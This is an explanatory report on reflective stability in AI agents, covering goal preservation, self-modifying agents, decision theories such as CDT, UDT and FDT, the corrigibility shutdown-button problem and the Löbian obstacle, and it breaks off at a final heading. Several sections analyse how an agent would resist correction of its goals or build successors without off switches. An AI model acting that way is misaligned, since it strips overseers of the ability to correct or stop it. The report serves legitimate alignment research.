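# Reflective Stability as a Criterion for Designing AI Agents

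## What reflective stability means

Reflective stability is a property of agents that can change themselves or build other agents. An agent is reflectively stable in some respect if, given a free choice of what to build, it would build only agents like it in that respect. The idea comes from theoretical work on artificial intelligence, where researchers use it to test designs. If an agent would replace itself with a different kind of agent as soon as it could, they take that as a sign that something is wrong with its design.

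Much of this work came out of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which called its theoretical programme "agent foundations". MIRI's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* describes the programme's aim as developing basic concepts and theory for AI systems whose design nobody yet knew. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) explain why the programme studied self-modification. Standard models of rational choice put the agent outside the world it acts on, like a person playing a video game. A real machine is made of the same sort of parts as its surroundings, so it can alter its own parts, and it is not obvious what would keep it from altering its goals in undesirable ways while trying to improve itself.

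The team left MIRI at the end of June 2024 to work independently. MIRI (2024) explained that Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, had grown pessimistic that such work would produce significant results in the time available.

Several of the field's definitions come from Arbital, a website project that ended in 2017. Yudkowsky, Soares, Paul Christiano and others wrote many of its articles on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want) between about 2015 and 2017, according to *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles*. The staff of LessWrong, a discussion forum, later moved Arbital's public pages to their own site, according to *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*.

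### Stability is always stability in some respect

In Arbital's *Reflective stability*, Yudkowsky calls an agent reflectively stable "in some regard" if it would build only successors that think similarly in that regard. A successor here is any agent it builds, including an edited version of itself.

An agent is reflectively stable with respect to a particular feature, so the question of whether it is stable is incomplete until that feature is named. For example, a chess program might replace its search routine with a faster one but never replace its goal of winning. It would be stable in its goal and unstable in its search routine, and the instability would not be a defect.

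*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) gives a more exact version. It divides an agent's life into moments, each with a single decision, and treats the agent at an earlier moment and the agent at a later one as two parties. The earlier agent trusts the later one if it does not prefer to modify the later one when given the opportunity. A set of properties "tiles" if earlier agents trust later ones even when the available modifications include some that would remove the properties. The name comes from floor tiles, since the same pattern repeats from each moment to the next.

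Under this definition, whether an agent trusts its later self depends on which modifications it can make. It may leave its later self alone if it can make only trivial edits, but rewrite it if it has more options. A property also rarely tiles by itself. For example, if an agent keeps a safety rule because it reasons carefully about consequences, an argument that its successors will keep the rule must also show that they will reason carefully. Demski and colleagues therefore prefer to study whole agent designs.

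They want such results even for systems that nobody intends to give access to their own code. Demski explains why in *Seeking Collaborators*, a description of his research project. If an AI system would remove its safety constraints given the chance, its operators are in effect fighting it, and their safety depends on never giving it that chance.

### Stability and consistency

Reflective consistency is a weaker property that is easy to confuse with reflective stability. An agent is reflectively *consistent* if it would approve of a successor like itself, and *stable* only if it would approve of no other kind. Arbital's example of an agent that is consistent but not stable is a satisficer, which accepts any option whose expected utility clears a fixed threshold. Utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is by the agent's own standard, and expected utility is its average over the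 possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A maximizer, by contrast, takes the option with the highest expected utility.

Suppose the satisficer's utility is money and its threshold is $20. It can build a copy of itself, which it expects to earn $25, or a maximizer, which it expects to earn $40. Both amounts exceed the threshold, so it approves of either choice. It is consistent because it approves of the copy, but it is not stable because it also approves of the maximizer.

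The satisficer doesn't have to build the maximizer. But suppose it chooses by coin toss, and every satisficer after it faces the same choice and does the same. The chance that the line still consists of satisficers after ten generations is then 1 in 1,024. The line also never returns to satisficers, because a maximizer with the same two options builds another maximizer to get $40 rather than $25. This should trouble anyone who chose a satisficer because it seemed less extreme than a maximizer.

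An agent can also fail both tests. The standard example is an agent that follows causal decision theory, the rule of choosing the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. In some situations, such an agent would choose to become one that doesn't follow this rule.

The satisficer also shows that the definition of trust is loose. Its rule gives it no preference for the $40 successor, since both options are good enough. It therefore trusts a copy of itself under Demski and colleagues' definition, yet it may build something else. Their definition rules out agents that prefer to change, while Arbital's also rules out agents that might change on a toss-up. The value of some mathematical results on the subject depends on how the definition treats ties.

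Writers use the terms "reflective stability" and "reflective consistency" in different ways. Demski uses "reflective consistency" as another name for the whole tiling problem. Yudkowsky's Arbital article on "reflectively consistent" features of agents describes agents that would turn only into agents like themselves, which is stability by his own definition. *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (Lucassen, Henry and colleagues, 2024) applies "reflective stability" to the narrower problem of designing alignment mechanisms that an AI would not disable if it could. In this report, "stability" always means the stronger property and "consistency" the weaker one.

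### Why goals tend to persist

Stability of the agent's goal has received the most attention. The classic argument comes from *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008), which held that almost all sufficiently advanced systems would protect their utility functions (the rules that assign utilities to outcomes) from modification. Suppose a machine that wants only paperclips is offered a rewrite that would make it want thumbtacks. It needs some standard for comparing the two futures, a point that *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) also makes with this pair of goals. Its only standard is paperclips, so it gives no weight to how pleased the rewritten machine would be with thumbtacks. It declines because the future in which it wants thumbtacks contains fewer paperclips.

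The same reasoning applies to people. Arbital's *Consequentialist preferences are reflectively stable by default* opens with an example in which someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill. He refuses because he is against murder and expects that taking the pill would lead to murders.

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Helena Ward, Jen Semler and their co-author object to the argument that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. They argue that it requires an agent to take the means to the goals it currently has. While an agent has the goal of making paperclips, it can pursue that goal properly. Once it has dropped the goal, it no longer has any reason to make paperclips. They conclude that the agent does not fail to be rational at any moment by giving up the goal.

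This objection may well be right about what rationality demands, but it weakens the prediction less. A machine that always takes the action with the highest expected number of paperclips must still choose whether to accept the rewrite, and it judges that choice by expected paperclips too. Accepting would lead to fewer, so it refuses. The argument depends on how the machine scores its options at the moment of choice, which can be modeled mathematically.

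### What the agent has to foresee

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) presents such a model. At each step the agent chooses an ordinary action and also chooses, without restriction, the utility function or the whole policy (the rule that maps its history to its next action) that it will use from the next step on. Designers who specify how such an agent values the future can choose the wrong utility function to evaluate it, either the agent's present one or the one it will have by then. They can also have the agent assume that the wrong policy will determine its later actions.

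Their example is a chess-playing agent that earns rewards between 0 and 1 and discovers a bug in its text interface. By typing a certain command, it can replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. To compare the outcomes using figures of our own, suppose each step counts nine tenths as much as the one before, so a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 10. Honest play earns an average of 0.5 per step, for a total of 5. After the rewrite, the agent has no reason to choose good moves, and its real chess reward drops to 0.1 per step.

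| Kind of agent | Utility function that judges the future | Policy assumed to choose later moves | Value of leaving itself alone | Value of the rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Future | Either | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Present | Present | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | Present | Future | 5 | 1.4 |

The hedonistic agent scores each future by the utility function it will have in that future. The rewrite gives it the highest possible score, so it accepts the rewrite. In the worst case that Everitt and colleagues describe, the agent then cares only about surviving to keep collecting its empty reward, and could be hard to stop.

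The ignorant agent judges outcomes by its present utility function but assumes that its present policy will keep choosing its actions even if it modifies itself. It is therefore indifferent to modifying itself and may damage itself by accident.

Only the realistic agent accounts for the downside. It expects 0.5 for the current move and 0.1 at every later step, a discounted total of 1.4, so it leaves the command alone.

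Everitt and colleagues prove a general version of each row. Their proof for the realistic agent is by induction. Suppose the agent now acts optimally by its original utility function and is considering a successor policy that would act worse after at least one possible observation. Because the agent gives every possible observation some probability, choosing that successor has a lower expected value than keeping the original policy, so an optimal agent will not choose it. The next policy is therefore optimal too, and the same argument applies at the step after that.

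"Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents" concludes that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the effects of its modifications and judges them by its current utility function. The "only if" rests on the four combinations of meeting or failing these two conditions, not on a survey of every conceivable way of valuing the future. The paper covers the last combination by noting that a hedonistic agent that foresees its future policy also tampers with itself.

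Hibbard had already proved in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) that an agent of this general type will not choose to modify its utility function. But his agent modifies itself only for a strict gain, so it resolves every tie by staying the same. Everitt and colleagues point out that his result therefore holds even for ignorant agents, which see no gain in any self-modification. Their own theorem allows the agent to break ties in any way and shows that it will still make only harmless changes, such as a rewrite that runs faster and acts just as well. This result is much closer to stability in Arbital's sense.

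The theorem has assumptions, and they match the exceptions that Omohundro had listed. In a talk on his paper, Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, described three cases in which an agent would change its own utility function:

- The function might refer to itself, for instance by rewarding the agent for every moment at which its stored utility function reads zero.
- Storing the function might take up so much memory that deleting the unused parts pays.
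- The agent might gain by adding a taste for revenge and letting its rivals see it, so that its threats become credible. He credited this case to Carl Shulman.

Everitt and colleagues assume that neither utilities nor the agent's observations depend on how it has changed its own code, which excludes the first and third cases. Their model also ignores memory use, which excludes the second. Omohundro thought the first two cases were unlikely to matter. The third is harder to dismiss because it requires only other agents that can inspect the machine's goals and respond to them.

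The model also assumes that the agent knows what each modification would do. Arbital distinguishes wanting to keep one's preferences from succeeding at it. An agent will want to keep its preferences if it chooses actions by their consequences and understands how its code affects the world. To succeed, it must also be skilled at self-modification, or cautious enough to leave its code alone until it is.

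### Stable does not mean good

The same argument applies to Gandhi and the paperclip machine. It works for any goal an agent starts with, so it doesn't distinguish good goals from terrible ones. It is bad for a paperclip maximizer to stay a paperclip maximizer, and a note on Arbital's definition page anticipates that readers may therefore decide they want unstable agents. But instability means only that the machine might turn into something else, which could be better or worse. The satisficer that builds a maximizer, for example, is also unstable.

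Yudkowsky argues in *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom* that some faults should disappear as a self-improving AI becomes more capable. It has every reason to correct a misunderstanding of general relativity or learn to play poker better. But if it wants paperclips when its makers wanted human flourishing, it has no reason to change that goal, because nothing is wrong by its own standards. He thinks the same holds for an agent's prior (the probabilities it starts with before seeing any evidence) and for some decision theories. This was one of his reasons for having MIRI study decision theory rather than computer vision, because a sufficiently advanced AI would repair its own mistakes in vision but might never repair its mistakes in decision theory.

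Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their realistic agent has this problem. They measure its success by its initial utility function, and they concede that safety against self-modification helps little if that function is bad. Even with a sensible-looking function, the chess agent that refuses to rewrite its goal might still hack the chess program to get rewards for lost games, because that changes what the agent observes without changing its utility function.

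Some of the features designers would most like to keep are unstable in such an agent. A realistic agent designed to revise its utility function as it learns what people value would prefer to turn itself into one that has stopped learning, because later revisions count as losses under its current function. If its makers find a mistake in that function and try to correct it, the agent will resist them for the same reason it refused to rewrite itself.

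## Thought experiments that test decision theories and safety measures

An agent that judges every rewrite of itself by its present goals has reason to keep those goals, but it may still have reason to change how it chooses actions. MIRI's researchers argued against causal decision theory (CDT) on the grounds that a CDT agent that foresees certain situations would want to stop using CDT. They later applied a similar test to a proposed safety measure, a shutdown button.

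### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known of these situations, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. Box A contains $1,000 in plain view. Box B is closed and contains either $1 million or nothing. A player may take box B alone or both boxes. Before the player chooses, a predictor forecasts the choice and puts the million in box B only if it expects the player to take box B alone. Suppose its forecasts are right 99% of the time.

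Players who take only box B find the million 99 times in 100, so they average $990,000. Players who take both boxes get $1,000 in 99 cases and $1,001,000 in the remaining one, an average of $11,000.

A CDT agent takes both boxes anyway. By the time it chooses, box B is already full or empty, and its choice cannot change that. If the probability that box B is full is p, then box B alone is worth p × $1,000,000. Both boxes together are worth $1,000 more, whatever p is.

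Now suppose the agent hears about the game the day before the predictor makes its forecast. If it rewrites itself to take only box B, the rewrite will cause the predictor to expect this and fill the box. By CDT's own standard, the rewrite is worth $990,000 and staying the same is worth $11,000, so the agent rewrites itself.

Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, calls a decision algorithm reflectively inconsistent "whenever an agent using that algorithm wishes she possessed a different decision algorithm". By this definition CDT is inconsistent, so it cannot be stable either. However, Yudkowsky mentions that a CDT agent could be trivially consistent if it valued causal reasoning for its own sake so highly that no prize could make up for losing it.

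He also admits that he knows of no general formal method for computing a decision algorithm's expected utility. The inconsistency shows up only on particular problems, where one can work out what each algorithm would do and how much utility it would get.

### What a causal agent turns into

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) argues that a CDT agent would only partly repair itself, so its designers could not start with CDT and rely on the agent to correct all its flaws.

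In one thought experiment, an agent will play a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Before the copying, an agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) sees that any change it makes to itself will carry over to the copy. It therefore rewrites itself to cooperate, and expects 2 rather than 1.

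But suppose the agent misses that chance and gets another just after the copying. Changing its own code now has no causal effect on the copy's code. If the copy cooperates with probability p, cooperating earns 2p and defecting earns 2p + 1, so the agent does not modify itself to cooperate. The copy reasons the same way, so both defect and get 1 each. The agent's goal was the same at both times, but the copying changed which effects it could attribute to its own decision.

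A CDT agent that can rewrite itself would generally become an agent that always does what looks best by causal reasoning from the standpoint of the moment it rewrote itself. In Newcomb's problem, this new agent takes only box B if the predictor examined it after the rewrite, but takes both boxes if the predictor worked from a scan of the old agent. The new agent is usually called "Son of CDT", as in Arbital's *Son of CDT*.

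Soares and Fallenstein show what the remaining flaw could cost. A researcher has a copy of a wealthy AI system's original source code and can release a virus that would cost both of them $150 million. Once released, the virus can be stopped only if the AI pays $100 million. The researcher will release it only after confirming from the code that the AI would pay. The AI knows all this and can rewrite itself before the researcher decides.

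The AI should rewrite itself to refuse payment. The researcher could then predict this rewrite from the original code and would never release the virus. But a CDT agent assumes that its present choice cannot affect the researcher's prediction, which is based on the old code. If the virus will be released either way, refusing costs $150 million and paying costs $100 million, so the agent sees the rewrite as a loss. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that it might pay $49 million to avoid rewriting itself. Any agent it would choose to become has the same weakness.

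This is an example of Yudkowsky's worry that an advanced AI might never correct its mistakes in decision theory. It matters more for software than for people, because few people have been predicted in such detail, while a program's early code may be stored on someone else's computer.

### Counterfactual mugging and updateless decision theory

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) describes a puzzle that poses a problem for other decision theories as well as CDT. A perfectly honest predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $100, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. Nesov's original sums were $100 and $10,000, but smaller ones work as well.

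Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × (−$10) + ½ × $100 = $45, and a policy of refusing has an expected value of $0. Once the coin lands heads, paying costs $10 and brings in nothing, because the agent could have received the $100 only on tails. A CDT agent therefore refuses.

An agent that follows evidential decision theory, choosing the act it would be most pleased to learn it had chosen, also refuses to pay. According to LessWrong's page on updateless decision theory, both agents would have promised to pay if asked early enough. The evidential agent would agree at any time until it sees the coin, but the CDT agent would agree only until the predictor has scanned it, since after that its answer no longer affects the scan.

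Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), removes the conflict between the earlier and the later agent. An ordinary agent that sees heads discards the worlds in which the coin landed tails, then picks the best act for the worlds that remain. A UDT agent treats its own program as a function from inputs to outputs, and chooses the output for each input by considering how all the worlds it cares about would go if its program returned that output. It pays when it sees heads, because returning "pay" for the input "heads" loses $10 in the heads world but gains $100 in the tails world, where the predictor computes the same function.

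An agent that ranks policies by its initial probabilities, and keeps that ranking after every observation, has no reason to restrict its future choices. It will later do what it would have committed itself to do at the start.

Dai's original version chose the response to each input separately, which could lead it to settle for a smaller payoff. Suppose someone tosses a coin, shows it to the agent and offers a choice of $10 or $20, but pays nothing unless the agent would have made the same choice had the coin landed the other way. If the agent expects that it would have chosen $10 in the other case, it will choose $10 in this one too. Dai's corrected version picks the whole policy at once, so it always gets the $20.

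An agent that chooses policies but still reasons causally remains vulnerable to the researcher with the virus. To avoid this, it must also treat its decision as determining its algorithm's output wherever that algorithm runs, including inside the researcher's forecast. This requires reasoning about what would follow if a mathematical function had a value it does not have. Soares and Fallenstein wrote that nobody had a fully satisfactory account of how to do this.

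### Whether it can be rational to become irrational

Nearly everyone agrees that an agent should commit in advance to paying in the counterfactual mugging if it can. LessWrong's page on the puzzle notes that people disagree about what an agent should do if it made no commitment and a predictor now asks it for money. Many philosophers think it should keep the money, and that its earlier wish to be an agent that pays is irrelevant.

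Allan Gibbard and William Harper argued in 1978 that if a good predictor in Newcomb's problem pays people for being irrational, irrational people will get rich, but this does not make their choices rational. James Joyce, a defender of CDT, developed the point in 1999 with two characters, Rachel, who takes both boxes, and Irene, who takes one. Joyce argued that Rachel can admit she would be better off as Irene's type and still have chosen correctly given her own options. She envies Irene's options, which included a million dollars that was never available to Rachel.

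In Derek Parfit's example, the predictor is an ordinary person. A man's car breaks down in the desert, and he offers the only other driver a large reward to take him home. He cannot pay until they arrive. He never does what will be worse for him, and he cannot lie convincingly, so the driver sees that he won't pay once he is home and leaves him there. He would have done better if he were disposed to keep costly promises. Parfit concluded that it can be rational to make oneself irrational. On this view, CDT may recommend that people stop being CDT agents and still be right about which acts are rational, even when they later act against its recommendations.

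The later critics directed this argument at functional decision theory (FDT), a close relative of UDT that Yudkowsky and Soares proposed in 2017. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz considers someone who can escape ruin by making a single $1 payment to a blackmailer. An FDT agent refuses, because blackmailers tend not to target people who refuse. Schwarz calls this insane because the blackmail has already happened and the agent can no longer avoid it.

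In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) imagines the last person in the universe choosing between two open boxes. Left contains a bomb, and anyone who takes it will burn to death. Right is empty and costs $100. A long-dead predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion cases, put the bomb in Left because she expected the person to take Right. An FDT agent takes Left and burns to death. MacAskill objects that people who know for certain what each option will bring should take the better one, and that any plausible theory must respect this.

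In a comment on MacAskill's essay, Demski argued that taking Left is optimal by the probabilities that define the problem. A policy of taking Right costs $100 every time, while a policy of taking Left is free but carries a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning to death. Right would be the better policy only if death were worse than losing a hundred trillion trillion dollars. Demski thinks a decision problem should always specify how agents come to be in it, because that determines the probabilities by which to judge their choices.

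The arithmetic is right, but it applies to a policy, and MacAskill was asking about an act. He prefers a view he calls global CDT, on which an agent should apply causal reasoning separately to acts, characters and rules. Defecting in a prisoner's dilemma can then be the right act even if one should be the sort of person who cooperates.

A designer, however, can act only on the verdict about dispositions, because designers choose an AI system's program rather than its individual acts. Soares and Fallenstein use the copied agent to make this point, arguing that someone who programs an agent that will meet its own copy should not program it to follow CDT.

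Schwarz grants that an engineer's question is different, but he would still build a CDT agent and give it different preferences. Ordinary causal reasoning will lead a proud agent that would rather ruin its blackmailer than submit to refuse to pay. An agent that cares about its twin's prison sentence will cooperate. His agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks that situation practically never arises. This is a serious alternative, and it resembles the exception on Omohundro's list in which an agent gains by acquiring a taste for revenge. But it requires the designer to foresee which preferences will be useful and to accept an agent that really has them.

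More recently, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) tries to settle the matter by separating two subjects. Decision theory studies which acts are rational, while "commitment theory" studies what an agent should bind itself to do, and its advice matches FDT's. An agent can commit itself now, once and for all, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. If it later faces the bomb, it takes Left, though it may think the act irrational as it does so. The essay also identifies a gap in global CDT. If the agent did not anticipate the counterfactual mugging when it formed its dispositions, and has now learned how the coin landed, causal reasoning gives no weight to the other outcome, no matter how many dispositions and rules the agent evaluates.

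The philosophers are right that the criterion can't show CDT is wrong about which acts are rational just because a CDT agent would rewrite itself. But the prediction that the agent would rewrite itself holds whichever side is right about what "rational" means, and it is useful to a designer who needs to know what a machine will become.

### Fair and unfair problems

Some self-modifications are not evidence against the decision theory an agent started with. Yudkowsky describes a superintelligence that can read a parent's mind and threatens to kill the parent's daughter unless the parent chooses between two boxes solely by alphabetical order. A parent capable of self-modification would adopt an alphabetical rule for that choice. Yudkowsky thinks this casts no doubt on maximizing expected utility, and he would think less of an agent that failed to make the change. For any decision theory, one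 can construct an environment that penalizes agents for using it, so no theory could pass if every such case counted.

He therefore limits the test to what he calls decision-determined problems. In these, an agent's outcome may depend on what it chooses, or on what sort of choice it would make, but not on how it arrives at the choice. The alphabetical threat fails this condition, but Newcomb's problem meets it, since anyone who takes only box B does equally well, whatever their reasons. Nozick's original version does not quite qualify, because his predictor also left the box empty for players who decided by tossing a coin. CDT is reflectively consistent on a narrower class of problems, in which outcomes depend only on acts the agent has already performed.

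Critics suspect that the line between fair and unfair problems was drawn to favor one side. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz describes a case called Newcomb's Revenge. The boxes look the same as in Newcomb's problem, but the demon fills the closed one only for people who would take both boxes in the *original* problem. Everyone now takes both. Those who would have taken one box in the original leave with $1,000, and the others leave with $1,001,000. Schwarz considers this no more unfair than Newcomb's version, since each demon rewards a disposition.

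Yudkowsky's definition excludes the case because it lets outcomes depend only on choices that the agent actually faces somewhere in the problem, but a definition can't show why that restriction matters. The better defense is that some kinds of problem are more likely than others. In Yudkowsky's version of Parfit's hitchhiker, the rescue costs the driver $20 in food and gas and earns him $100 if the passenger pays, so he needs to know only whether this passenger will pay, whatever decision theory the passenger uses. People who deal with one another make such predictions all the time, and even a slightly accurate one makes CDT's calculation slightly wrong. It is much harder to think why anyone would reward a choice in a game that the other party will never play.

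Fairness therefore depends partly on the world an agent will live in, as both Schwarz and MacAskill insist. An unstable decision theory is a practical defect if AI systems mostly meet others that predict their actions, but if most don't, CDT may rarely give these systems a reason to rewrite their own decision procedures.

### The shutdown button

The same method can test a safety measure. In the 2015 paper *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong asked how to build an agent that shuts down when its operators press a button. Such an agent should have no incentive to cause or prevent the press. It should also pass the shutdown behavior on to any successor it builds.

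One proposal for an agent with a shutdown button gives it two utility functions, a normal one for its task and a shutdown one that rewards switching off. If nobody presses the button, the agent's score is its normal utility. If somebody does, its score is its shutdown utility plus a correction. Given the agent's earlier action, the correction equals the normal utility expected without a press minus the shutdown utility expected with one. This makes the expected score the same in both cases, so the agent gains nothing by guarding the button or pressing it. After a press the correction is fixed, so the agent can improve its score only by shutting down.

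The problem arises when the agent builds something. Suppose it can build a factory robot with an off switch, which will make 100 widgets, or leave out the switch to save a little material and get 101. The shutdown function assigns 1 to obeying a press and 0 to ignoring it.

| Robot | Score if nobody presses | Shutdown utility after a press | Correction | Total score after a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
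| With off switch | 100 | 1 | 99 | 100 |
| Without off switch | 101 | 0 | 101 | 101 |

The robot without a switch ignores the button, but the correction makes up for the whole loss. The agent therefore plans as though nobody would press the button, so it leaves out the switch to gain one widget. If including the switch didn't reduce the number of widgets, the agent would be indifferent, much like the satisficer choosing between a copy of itself and a maximizer. Either way, the agent has no reason to give its successors the behavior that its designers gave it. Soares and his co-authors found no proposal that met all their requirements and left the problem open.

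In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), Elliott Thornley instead proposes training agents to have preferences only between courses of events that last equally long, so that an agent would never prefer a longer run to a shorter one. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent maximizes expected utility while ignoring the probability of being shut down at any particular time. It would not use resources to keep people away from the shutdown button. By the same reasoning, it would not use resources to remove an off switch from a successor, but it also seems to have no reason to use them to install one.

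## Proofs about agents that build their own successors

One thought experiment is enough to show that an agent would give up part of its design, but it takes a proof to show that the agent would keep that part through every change it could make. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff looked for such a proof in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013) and found that the most obvious kind of agent could not approve even a copy of itself.

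### The Löbian obstacle

The agent has a goal, G, which every outcome either meets or fails to meet. It reasons in a formal system (a fixed set of axioms and rules of inference) strong enough for arithmetic. It takes an action only if it can prove in this system that the action will achieve G.

Suppose this agent, the parent, is thinking of building a successor with the same goal, the same formal system and the same rule for choosing actions. The successor may think faster or know more, so the parent can't work out in advance what it will do. The parent would have to argue in general terms:

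1. The successor will take an action only if the system proves that the action leads to G.
2. Whatever the system proves is true.
3. Therefore any action the successor takes will lead to G.

The second step fails because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in the 1950s. For any statement S, a system of this kind can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" only if it can prove S itself.

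The proof uses a self-referential sentence, L, defined as "if L is provable, then S". Suppose the system has proved "if S is provable, then S is true". If L were provable, the system would prove L and, because it can check its own proofs, would also prove that L is provable. From these two results it would prove S, so S would be true by the assumption. The system has therefore proved "if L is provable, then S", which is L itself. Since L is provable, S follows.

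If S is "0 = 1", a consistent system cannot prove "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1", because it would then prove that 0 = 1. The parent faces the same limit, so it can use step 2 only for statements it has already proved. It would need its own proof that each action the successor might take leads to G, and if it could produce all those proofs beforehand, it would have little reason to build the successor.

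The parent can avoid this problem by reasoning in a stronger system than its successor. If T is the successor's system and T+1 is T with extra axioms to the effect that whatever T proves is true, then a parent that uses T+1 can approve a successor that uses T. But that successor can approve only agents that use a still weaker system. A line of agents that starts at T+100 reaches T after a hundred generations, and each generation can prove less than the one before, even though the rewrites were supposed to be improvements.

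Yudkowsky and Herreshoff traced the obstacle to three requirements, each of them reasonable:

- The *Vingean principle* says that an agent should be able to trust a successor without predicting its particular actions. The name refers to the novelist Vernor Vinge, who argued that nobody can foresee exactly what a smarter mind will do.
- The *tiling principle* says that an agent should be able to approve a successor that chooses actions by the same standard as itself.
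- The *naturalistic principle* says that an agent should treat itself as part of the world, and judge changes to its own code as it judges any other action.

Giving up the naturalistic principle doesn't solve the problem, because the agent can modify itself indirectly. The designers could add a special rule that lets the agent rewrite itself without the usual proof, as long as the new version keeps the old goal and the old standard. But the agent could also build a machine that opens it up and rewrites its code. This would produce the same new version, but the special rule doesn't cover building machines, so the agent would still need a proof it can't have. A special rule against self-modification doesn't prevent it either, since an outside machine could make the forbidden change.

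Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, finds the same difficulty outside formal proof search, in the standard logics that philosophers and game theorists use for knowledge and belief. The most common logic of knowledge has an axiom that whatever an agent knows is true. If its agents can also consider sentences about their own knowledge, such as "if I know this sentence, then 1 + 1 = 2", Löb's argument applies, and the agents end up knowing every statement, including false ones. The usual logic of belief, which assumes that nobody believes a contradiction, fails in a similar way. Ahrenbach proposes two logics with weaker axioms that avoid the problem. He keeps the axiom that knowledge is true because dropping it would need a philosophical defense, which he does not attempt.

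### Two workarounds

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff treated the difficulty as a gap in the theory of how a rational agent should reason about itself, and did not think it would prevent anyone from building AI. Their paper presents two technical ways around the difficulty.

One approach replaces the finite chain of systems with an endless list, T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, in which each system can prove that the next is sound. If every system simply had an axiom saying that the next is sound, the systems would be inconsistent. Instead, system *n* has an axiom saying that system *n* + 1 is sound if the number *n* passes a certain test, such as not encoding a proof of a contradiction in standard set theory. Assuming set theory is consistent, every number passes, and a system can check this for any particular number. Each system can therefore prove that the next is sound.

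But the systems also prove that some number fails the test, which would end the list. This false statement about arithmetic keeps them consistent, but it could also lead an agent into a bad decision. Suppose a program checks the numbers in order and stops when it finds one that fails. The agent could prove that the program will stop, and might choose a plan that achieves its goal only if the program stops, but the program would run forever.

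The other workaround, due to Benja Fallenstein, involves no false belief. It adds a symbol, κ, for an unspecified whole number. The agent then has to prove only that an action is safe for κ steps, rather than forever. Full trust in its own proofs is replaced by a weaker axiom: if the system proves something about κ, and κ is greater than zero, then the same is true of κ − 1.

This is just enough for the parent to approve a copy of itself. The successor will act only on a proof that its action is safe for κ steps, and from this the parent may conclude that the action is safe for κ − 1 steps. Building the successor took one step, so if the parent can show that this step was safe, the total is the κ steps its own rule requires. The successor can use the same argument for its own successor, with no loss of strength.

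The weakness of this method is that the agent can prove less about its own safety than an outside observer can. The observer can replace κ with any number and conclude that the agent is safe for that long. The agent can't even prove that κ is greater than zero, because its weaker axiom would then become full trust in its own proofs and Löb's theorem would apply again. It therefore approves its successor based on a guarantee that, for all it can prove, covers no time at all. The method also suits only goals that can be checked step by step, such as never causing an explosion, which excludes goals of eventually getting something done.

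### From proof to probability

Real agents rarely have proofs about what their actions will lead to, so a useful theory has to deal with probabilities. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff showed with an example that the argument for trusting a successor does not carry over directly to probabilities. Suppose a parent accepts any act with an expected value above $20. An act that pays $50 if a coin lands heads and $10 if it lands tails passes, because it is worth $30 on average. But if a successor sees the coin and proposes the act only when it has landed tails, the act is worth $10 every time it is proposed, which is below the parent's threshold.

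The parent's estimate of $30 was correct, but it left out what the parent could learn from the successor's proposing the act. Proofs don't have this problem, because once an agent has proved that an act leads to its goal, no further information can undo the proof, including who suggested the act or when. Expected values change with new information, so a parent that relies on them also has to trust how its successor chooses acts.

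Probability has an advantage, however, because Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing this in 2013. His counterexample is a system that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and can prove that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to one. Let F be a contradiction. The system can prove that F's probability is below 90%. It can therefore also prove "if F has a probability of at least 90%, then F is true", since a conditional with a false first half is always true. If Löb's theorem carried over, the system would have to prove F, but it can prove that F is false. So a system can trust its own high probabilities in cases where Löb's theorem would prevent it from trusting its own proofs.

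This left open whether a suitable system existed. Paul Christiano and colleagues had shown in the same year that a system could assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities and be right to within any margin of error, however small. Their paper, *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, warned that the result did not remove the Löbian obstacle. It said the theory still needed a version that a computer could run and a worked example of a self-modifying agent that used it.

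Demski later gave up on the proof-based approach. He thought that results based on probability could be strong enough, and that the solutions looked less suspicious. He also thought expected value better described how agents act. He considered an agent that must prove each of its actions safe a worse model than a system whose designers prove something about it as a whole.

He still expects Löb's theorem, or something like it, to matter for cooperation between agents. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, extended the theorem to agents with limited memory and time. Some work still follows the older approach. *Working through a small tiling result* (2025) considers a program that accepts any successor it can prove safe. The program fails to prove itself safe, but a small change to its rule restores its trust in itself.

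### Theorems for updateless agents

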